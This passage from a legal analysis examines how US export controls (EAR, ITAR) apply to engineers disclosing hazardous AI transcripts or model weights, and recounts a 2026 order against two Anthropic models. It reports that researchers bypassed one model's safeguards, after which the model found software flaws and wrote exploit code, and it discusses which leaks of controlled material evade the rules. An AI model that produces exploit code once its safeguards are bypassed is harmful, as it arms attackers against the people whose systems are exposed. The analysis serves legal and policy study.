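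Much of the sharing in Roth's case took place between colleagues on an American campus, and the data was not classified. The law could treat an AI engineer who shows a weapons-related transcript to a foreign colleague the same way. However, Roth was working on a military contract that restricted foreign nationals, while an AI engineer may have no notice that a commercial model has produced technical data. Roth also shared the data to get research done, not to warn anyone of a danger, so the court did not have to decide whether a public-interest motive would matter.

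Roth's case is most worrying for a careful whistleblower. The export officer's warning helped show that Roth knew he was breaking the law. An engineer who asks the company's export lawyers about a transcript, hears that it is controlled and sends it to a foreign regulator anyway would give prosecutors similar evidence. Someone who never asked would be harder to convict, although deliberately avoiding the answer is no defense.

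## Exclusions for published information, research and vulnerability reports

The export rules exclude public information, so publishing a controlled transcript would largely solve the export-control problem under the EAR, although publication brings other legal risks. Publishing it probably would not solve the problem under ITAR.

### Published information under the EAR

Section 734.7 of the EAR, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* sets out, excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It gives five examples:

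- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy one
- libraries and other collections open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference, trade show or similar event that the interested public can attend
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to certain people, with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

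The examples follow the words "such as", so other forms of publication can qualify too. A confidentiality agreement plainly counts as a restriction on further dissemination, but the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2016 rule that copyright does not.

A company's internal safety finding fails this test until someone publishes it, even if every employee can open the file or the company has shown it to customers who promised to keep it secret. The exclusion also covers only the information that is published. A company that announces that its model gave useful help with a listed toxin has published that statement, but not the steps in the underlying transcript.

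Two kinds of material can stay under control even after publication: certain encryption software, and files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception shows that when the government wants to control something people have already posted, it writes that into the rule. Section 734.7 has no such exception for pathogens, hacking techniques or the output of AI models.

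The example about submissions could help an engineer who approaches the press. It covers material sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers in the United States or abroad, and it applies to newspapers as well as academic journals. Under an older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a researcher needed no license to send a paper to a foreign journal for review. An engineer who writes an article containing a controlled passage and submits it to a London newspaper to print in full therefore has a good argument that the EAR do not apply. The argument fails if the engineer hands over the passage as background and asks the newspaper not to print it, which is the arrangement a careful journalist would prefer.

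### Publication without permission

Under section 734.7, information counts as published if the public can obtain it, regardless of who released it or whether that person had the right to. Commenters raised this issue when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the current wording in 2015. BIS reported the next year that one commenter had observed that, under the draft, publishing controlled technology would itself end the control. Another called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and a third warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the definition and confirmed that the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to technology published in the ways it describes. Another commenter said the definition did not seem to cover information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". BIS agreed and said that other laws and regulations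 deal with such cases.

The better reading of that last answer is that unauthorized publication counts as publication under the EAR and that the owner must seek remedies under other laws. The answer could be read as leaving the question open, but BIS heard the objection and still added no condition about ownership or permission. An engineer who posts Document C, the set of hazardous transcripts, against the company's wishes probably does not violate the EAR by doing so, but could face claims for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets. The trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials would not cover a public posting.

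A prosecutor might still argue that the upload sent controlled technology abroad an instant before the public could read it. BIS's reply to the first commenter makes this argument hard to sustain, but that reply appears in the explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself. The steps before publication are riskier. If the engineer first emails the transcript to a friend in Berlin for a technical opinion, that is an ordinary export, and posting it on a password-protected page does not count as publication.

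The exclusion in section 734.7 also covers only the information itself. US persons still have a separate duty not to support weapons work, even through a service that involves no controlled item. Someone who posted instructions for producing a pathogen, knowing that a particular group was waiting for them, would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

### Fundamental research

The second exclusion protects research before it is published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, section 734.8 of the EAR, applies to research in science, engineering or mathematics with results of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The EAR do not control technology from such research if the researchers intend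 to publish it and are free to do so. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect patent rights or remove proprietary information it supplied, but it may not keep a general veto.

A company laboratory can qualify, because the rule no longer depends on where the research takes place. An AI developer's internal findings usually won't qualify, since the staff have agreed not to publish without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says that once a company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, the technology in them becomes subject to the EAR.

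A company's decision to suppress research can create a legal obstacle to exposing that decision. Suppose a safety team studies how well a model explains how to write attack software, and the company has agreed that the team will publish everything. The team can share drafts with foreign colleagues without a license. If executives later decide to suppress the study, the same draft can become controlled technology, and an employee who then shows it to a foreign expert may need a license. The research exclusion applies again if the company lifts its restrictions.

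A whistleblower statute that cancelled the employee's confidentiality agreement for certain reports would probably not have this effect. It would free the employee to speak to particular officials, whereas the test in section 734.8 is whether the researchers are free to publish without restriction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that university research is fundamental research unless the university team signs an agreement giving the model's developer control over publication. The undated BIS page *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. An independent academic who gets a public model to misbehave and plans to publish the results may therefore discuss them freely with foreign colleagues, while an employee who finds the same behavior in-house may not.

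However, the exclusion has two limits that matter for hazardous results. First, it covers what the research produces, not controlled technology that someone supplies for it. A developer that gives a controlled transcript to a university team still has to consider the nationality of the team's members. Second, it covers only results that the researcher intends to publish. If a researcher publishes a finding but withholds the dangerous steps, as the Law Reform Institute did with its weapons categories, those steps remain controlled because the researcher doesn't intend to publish them.

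### ITAR's narrower public domain

ITAR's equivalent exclusion is harder to satisfy. Under *Public domain*, 22 C.F.R. § 120.34, the information must be published and generally accessible through one of eight channels: bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, release in any form after government approval, and fundamental research at accredited US universities. The list does not mention websites. The research channel also excludes a company's safety team, even one that works openly.

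For years the State Department held that publishing technical data required its permission, and an earlier version of ITAR made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for obtaining it. The department repealed that provision effective January 1, 1985, in response to First Amendment concerns, according to the trial court's 2016 opinion in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. The department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a new definition under which data released without authorization would remain controlled. The proposal would also have made it a violation to pass on such data knowing that its release was unauthorized. The department maintained that the need for authorization was "not new".

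The proposal never became law. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted new definitions of "export" and "release" but left the public domain for a separate rulemaking. As of February 2026, the text still did not require authorization.

The law firm Stagg challenged the department's reading. It wanted to use technical data from books and libraries in public talks on export law, and feared prosecution because the government had never approved the original publication. The federal appeals court in New York held in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (Leval, 2020) that, under the regulation's unambiguous terms, published information available through a listed channel is in the public domain whether or not the government approved its release. It said the department's contrary 2015 statement "has no effect". The court then dismissed the case because the firm needed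 no license and so had no grievance.

Unauthorized publication can therefore also count under ITAR if it takes a listed form. But Stagg planned only to repeat what was already in bookstores and libraries. The appeals court did not hold that the first person to release technical data may do so without a license, and Leval expressly declined to decide how the rule applies to material found only on the internet. The trial judge had gone further, holding that some online collections are "libraries" but the internet as a whole is not, and that putting technical data on the open web is an export. The appeals court vacated that judgment, so it is not binding, but it is still the most direct judicial answer in the case, and it is bad for the engineer. Posting a weapons passage from Document C would probably be an unlicensed export and probably would not put the passage in the public domain.

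The case is also relevant to AI models that use public sources. The court held that combining public data does not by itself make it controlled, but that changing its technical content does. The government argued that even combining public data can create new technical data if someone with the necessary expertise does it in order to apply the result to a weapon. The court did not need to decide this, because Stagg's purpose was educational. Using a model to turn twenty scattered papers into working instructions for a missile part is closer to what the government described than a law firm preparing slides is.

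### Open posting and confidential reports

The EAR can be more lenient toward a public posting than toward a private report. The table applies both sets of rules to the same unpublished, controlled passage.

| What the engineer does | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Posts it on an open website | Probably outside the rules | Probably an export that needs authorization |
| Submits it to a foreign newspaper to print in full | Probably outside the rules | Needs authorization |
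| Sends it in confidence to a foreign regulator | May need a license, depending on the subject and the country | Needs authorization |

How often this matters depends on the regulator. A disclosure to the EU AI Office may already need no license because of the Australia Group treatment or the cybersecurity exception. It matters more often for countries outside those arrangements. Brazil does not belong to the Australia Group, so an engineer would need a license to warn a Brazilian agency in confidence if the warning included details of how to produce a listed toxin. If the engineer instead posted the same details online, where anyone could read them, the EAR would probably not apply.

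The rule is rational because a license requirement achieves little once everyone has the information, and requiring a license to publish would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. But the result is perverse for dangerous material, because the disclosure likely to do the most harm faces the least export regulation. The engineer can usually avoid the choice by sending the regulator a summary of what the model did, without the controlled steps. If the regulator needs the steps to believe the warning, the lawful course is to apply for a license, which may take too long.

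### The encryption cases

Harvard Law Review describes section 734.7 as codifying First Amendment values. Courts considered those values most closely in the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption software as a munition and three people sued for the right to distribute it.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department answered that anyone could export the book but that the disk was a defense article. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington refused to review that classification and rejected Karn's First Amendment claim. He reasoned that the government was regulating the disk because foreigners could use it to hide their communications, not because it disliked what the code expressed. Control over commercial encryption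 then moved to the Commerce Department, and the appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the constitutional question. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the distinction between printed and electronic code in its 2016 rule, which has notes that exempt a printed book of encryption source code but leave the electronic version subject to the EAR.

Daniel Bernstein had more success, for a time. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he submitted an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He sued in 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the ITAR licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement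 to get permission before speaking) because it lacked procedural safeguards. In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed her decision on May 6, 1999.

EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* accurately summarizes the panel as ruling that the First Amendment protects source code and that the rules against publishing it were unconstitutional. The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the court ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court returned the case to Judge Patel, who ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The panel's opinion is not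 binding precedent, although lawyers still cite its reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the appellate decision that survived. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but needed a license to post the code online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the restrictions were lawful, because the government had since changed them.

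An engineer's written explanation of a danger is more obviously speech than source code, and certainly more than model weights. But *Junger* suggests that a court would also consider whether the explanation works as a set of instructions. No employer restricted what the three plaintiffs could publish, and none of them was disclosing a company's confidential documents, so the cases leave open how much protection an employee gets for doing so.

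A jury convicted Chi Mak, an engineer at a California naval contractor, of trying to export technical data to China. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld ITAR's restrictions because they depend on what the data can be used for, not on the speaker's viewpoint. One reason it gave was that ITAR exempts published scholarly work. Mak was not a whistleblower, but the court's reasoning would also apply to one who sent weapons data abroad privately.

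### How security researchers won an exemption

Computer security researchers faced a problem similar to the engineer's and persuaded governments to change the rules. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control intrusion software tools and the technology for developing such software. Its members were concerned about companies selling surveillance products to repressive governments.

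BIS proposed a US version in May 2015. Researchers replied that the wording covered their everyday work. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product could have needed a license to tell the company how an attacker would exploit it. Security teams with staff in several countries could have needed licenses to talk among themselves during an attack. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses. BIS received almost 300 comments, dropped the proposal, and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

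In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS adopted both exclusions in an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, and issued a final version that May. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organizations responsible for resolving it or coordinating that work. Neither definition requires permission from the researcher's employer or the company whose product has the flaw. Because these are exclusions, nobody has to apply for a license or wait for one before sharing the information.

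Most reports of an AI jailbreak will not need the exemption, because a jailbreak is typically just text, and explaining it does not usually explain how to develop software that breaks into a computer. A report of an attack that takes over an AI agent and makes it steal files from the machine it runs on may need the exemption. If such a report did contain controlled technology, sending it to the model's developer to get the flaw fixed would fit the exemption well, but sending it to a journalist would not, because the journalist would have no role in fixing the flaw.

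The exemption is harder to apply to disclosures to the EU AI Office, and an engineer who relied on it would be taking a risk. The AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it, so the engineer could argue that the office coordinates the remedy. But governments wrote the exemption with software makers and emergency response teams in mind, and deciding whether a company broke the law is different from coordinating a remedy.

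An evaluation report fits the exemption less well, because it usually describes what the model can do rather than a flaw that someone can patch. If the report shows that the model found a way into a company's database software, the engineer may send the details to that company under the exemption. Sending the same details to a regulator as evidence of the model's hacking ability serves a different purpose. The exemption applies only to the cyber entries on the control list. The entries for pathogens and toxins have no equivalent, so an engineer who reports a controlled biological passage to a foreign body that could get the model fixed must still rely on the ordinary country rules or obtain a license.

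## The 2025 control on model weights and its removal

From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Control List had an entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091. It came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted exports of advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule, but it shows what a control written specifically for AI models might cover, and a future administration could revive the approach.

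### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 controlled the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Developers had to count operations in the main training run and any later fine-tuning, but not in collecting the data.

BIS used a very simple network to illustrate how to count training operations. Each parameter needs two operations when the network processes an item of training data and four more when the training program corrects the network, so the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of items. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

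Training a small model on a large model's output did not necessarily avoid the control. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from another model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A small model that took 10^25 operations to train, mostly on unpublished output from a model with unpublished weights that took 1.2 × 10^26, would count as at least 1.3 × 10^26.

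The entry excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, on the reasoning that nobody would divert a closed model if they could download a better one. A closed model qualified if it had been trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Each stronger open model could therefore have freed more closed models from control. A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

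### Models built on open ones

If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new model stayed exempt unless the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives the fixed number as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5 × 10^25.) The reference figure was the number of operations needed to match the best published model, not the open model's own training total. BIS used the same figure to exclude weaker closed models.

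Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 4 × 10^25 more. The total of 2.4 × 10^26 is well above the main threshold, so the company needs the exemption. Whether the company qualifies depends on the reference figure.

| Operations needed to match the best published model | 25% of that figure | Limit on added training | Status of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
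| 8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Exempt |

The result changes at 1.6 × 10^26, because 25% of that is exactly the 4 × 10^25 that the company added. A reader who took 25% of the open model's own total would always get 5 × 10^25 and conclude that the new model was exempt. An employee with the company's training records could have known every number except the one that determined whether the new model was exempt. The problem was hypothetical in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open model above 10^26.

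### Who could receive the weights

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a license. BIS would presume approval for 18 listed allies, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and ten of the EU's 27 members. It would presume denial for recipients headquartered anywhere else outside the United States.

License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) removed the need for a license in many commercial cases. It covered recipients headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, including their sites in other countries, except in Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China. Recipients had to store the weights in a highly secure facility. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the security standards, which included dedicated storage devices, windowless server rooms, vetted staff and limits on how fast data could leave through any connection.

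The rule required no license to release weights inside the United States to a foreign national (a "deemed export") if that person was a "permanent regular employee" of an organization headquartered in the United States or a listed ally. A Chinese researcher on the permanent staff of a California developer could therefore work with the weights without a license.

The control also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained the model on advanced chips subject to the EAR. An employee of a French developer could have needed American permission to send weights made in France to a regulator in Poland, which was not on the list.

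### What the control would have meant for disclosures

If the engineer's model was above the threshold and no exclusion applied, 4E091 would have covered the weights in Document D but not the training recipe or the architecture. The entry set no minimum quantity, so even a fragment too small to run was apparently controlled. The engineer could have argued that a useless fragment is not "technology", but nobody tested that argument.

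The engineer could have shown the weights to a foreign manager on the permanent staff or to an American official in the United States. Sending them to the EU AI Office would have been harder. Belgium was a listed ally, but License Exception AIA would have applied only if the office stored the weights in a facility that met the security standards, and an ordinary reporting portal is unlikely to meet them. The same condition would have applied to a London newspaper. In either case the engineer could have applied for a license, with a good chance of approval under the written rules, but an application to export an employer's secret weights would almost certainly have drawn attention.

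The deemed-export exemption did not require the foreign employee to work for the model's developer. Read literally, it would have let the engineer give the weights to a British staff reporter for an American newspaper in New York, but not to a British freelancer. BIS probably did not intend this.

Posting all the weights on an open website would probably have taken them outside the control, because the EAR's definition of "published" does not depend on who released the information. BIS defended the exemption for open weights by citing the benefits when developers choose to release them, such as letting small research groups study safety. It did not discuss leaks, even though it justified the control partly by the danger that a single diverted copy would be hard to stop from spreading, and a public leak would cause that kind of spread.

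No related entry covered training methods or test results. The closest, 4E001, controls technology for listed computers and software, and BIS had not classified model weights as either. The recipe in Document D would therefore have stayed EAR99 unless some other entry covered it. BIS reasoned that a hostile country with the architecture and code still could not use the model without its weights, or train new weights without thousands of advanced chips.

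Data center operators had to meet the security standards only if they wanted to use certain authorizations. The standards required them to treat "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as highly confidential, alongside the weights, and to run a program to detect insider threats. Such a program might well have caught an employee who was copying files to expose wrongdoing, but the standards did not make it an offense for an employee to describe a training method.

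The control would not have affected the other documents. The memo about the skipped test and the summary of test scores contained no weights. The transcripts were the model's output, and BIS expressly placed no new restrictions on using models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to a model and receive answers. A whistleblower would rarely need to disclose weights. They matter most when the whistleblower claims that a model has a hidden fault that outsiders can find only by examining its internals.

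### Reasons for and against controlling weights

Developers train their models and build their products to refuse certain dangerous requests. BIS justified the control partly by arguing that someone with the weights can remove these protections more easily than someone who uses the model through an API. It also argued that a recipient of the weights avoids the most expensive part of making a model, months of training on thousands of chips, and that a terrorist group that obtained them could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, whereas a company can close an API customer's account.

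These are good reasons for keeping weights secure, but counting operations may not identify the right models. BIS called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for performance and chose 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign developers. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. It also noted that secret improvements in algorithms let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing power. A developer with better methods could therefore build a dangerous model that stayed below the threshold. A license requirement also does little to prevent theft, although the security conditions would have helped.

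The Trump administration objected mainly to the rule as a whole. The Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to the research firm Kharon, the announcement also said that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That complaint applied mostly to the limits on chips. The control on weights used the same list of allies, but few foreign customers expected to receive the weights of a leading closed model, because developers guarded them closely. The administration therefore left much of the security case for controlling weights unanswered.

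### From non-enforcement to formal removal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its publication, but BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it had told officials not to enforce the rule and planned to rescind and replace it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the webpage version of the announcement described the rescission as "announced" and a PDF version as "initiated".

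On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and the head of GAO before they take effect, so that Congress can disapprove them. The Commerce Department replied that it had only begun a process and explained how it would use its enforcement discretion.

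In a May 12, 2026 decision, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But it concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, because it was definitive, applied to every exporter and suspended the licensing requirements in practice. The Commerce Department's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market supported this conclusion. GAO contrasted the policy with an earlier Justice Department memo on prosecuting illegal border crossings, which changed how prosecutors used their resources but not what the law required. Under GAO's reasoning, the Commerce Department should have submitted the policy to Congress first. The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

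The formal repeal was slow. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later and then planned to finish by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The interim final rule that removed 4E091 took effect on November 19, 2026, exactly a year after Warren's request. Morrison Foerster notes that it kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that concern chips.

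For the 18 months between the announcement and the repeal, anyone who sent covered weights abroad without a license or an exception violated a regulation that was still in force, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. An individual's risk was small, since a prosecutor would have struggled to prove a willful violation of a rule that the government had publicly disowned. Some risk remained because the department could have changed its policy without issuing a new regulation.

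The rest of the EAR, including the end-use rules and the cyber entries, applied to weights throughout. BIS also kept its power to issue is-informed letters, which do not depend on an ECCN. It used that power against Anthropic in June 2026, while 4E091 was still on the control list.

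## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick acted after the government learned that researchers at another company had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. He withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

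### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had worked with the government to test Fable 5 and that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

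Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model and had not previously mentioned a national security threat.

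Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans whose access the order did not restrict.

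The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it compared. By June 24 the government had not publicly explained its concern, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

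On June 26, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that removed the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments,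 according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### How an is-informed letter works

The June 12 order was an is-informed letter. The published regulations already let BIS send these letters, so it does not have to propose a rule and invite comments each time. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter.

BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government does not publish them, and they often come before broader public restrictions. A letter binds the company that receives it, so no one else needs to be told for it to work. Secrecy can also help in chip cases, where a public notice might warn a suspected buyer.

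These reasons apply less well to a product that people worldwide were using. The chip letters concerned sales to specific customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign person. Anthropic announced the order the same evening, and reporters had copies within days. If the company had stayed silent, its users would have seen only that the models had stopped working.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters do not require their formal sign-off. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of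 the risks of the model's spread.

Kessler added that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does that kind of assessment. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because officials might consider even a small chance of failure unacceptable in a model that is very good at hacking. But neither the company's account nor Kessler's testimony shows what standard the government applied.

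### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds on which Lutnick relied. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

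On June 18, four members of the House asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, they wrote, section 4817 requires before it can identify a model as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler's comparison with license applications does not answer the members, who asked about a different procedure. The department could argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for public comment. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it does not settle whether the statute allows the department to act before public comment.

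The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm that criticizes much of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But it objects that BIS used a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

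Commerce could reply that an intelligence service can work through a front company in a friendly country, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. Anthropic already prohibited access from within China, which makes indirect access the more likely route. This argument might justify restricting customers in many countries, but it is a much weaker reason to restrict a Canadian on Anthropic's staff, unless BIS had reason to think that person would pass the model on.

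### Whether a model is technology

Even if the risk was real, BIS can only control an item that is subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using something, and Lutnick did not say what the Anthropic models were necessary for. The definition does mention "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, long before products like these existed.

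Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to the model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Lutnick did not rely on ECCN 4E091, however, which is the unenforced control on weights. Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers, so ordinary users never receive them. An order limited to weights would have affected the foreign employees who worked with them directly and left the public service running.

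### Whether answering a prompt is a release

Commerce could restrict ordinary users only by treating access to the running model as an export. Harvard Law Review objects that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had said that potential access to technology is not a release, and under its earlier cloud opinions, remote use of software was not an export.

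Commerce's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers such as DeepSeek of doing this, so it could hardly dismiss the danger.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing chatbots to software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the EAR exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. The comparison is persuasive for foreign users in the United States. It is less helpful for users abroad because the exemption does not apply to them, although using a chatbot does not involve sending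 them a program. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on all use.

Rozenshtein points out that Commerce could also treat some of a model's answers, such as an explanation of how to develop software for cyberattacks, as controlled technology. A user who reads the explanation has plainly received it, which avoids the problem of access. But the cyber entries on the control list could cover an explanation of how to write an exploit without covering the exploit itself.

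The larger difficulty is that Lutnick restricted entire models, which also answer questions about tax law and cooking, rather than particular answers. Harvard Law Review notes that answers a model has not yet written are at most potential access. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal theory would then depend on the disputed facts about the bypass.

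Mayer Brown sees the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacked power over remote use in June. The bill does not settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt, but Mayer Brown's view fits how BIS had read its own rules for years.

Sanctions law may not have been a better basis for the order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main sanctions statute, lets the Treasury Department restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But Harvard Law Review points out that IEEPA protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the EAR's exclusion for published software. That defense looks weak because the public could use Fable 5 but not obtain a copy.

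### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

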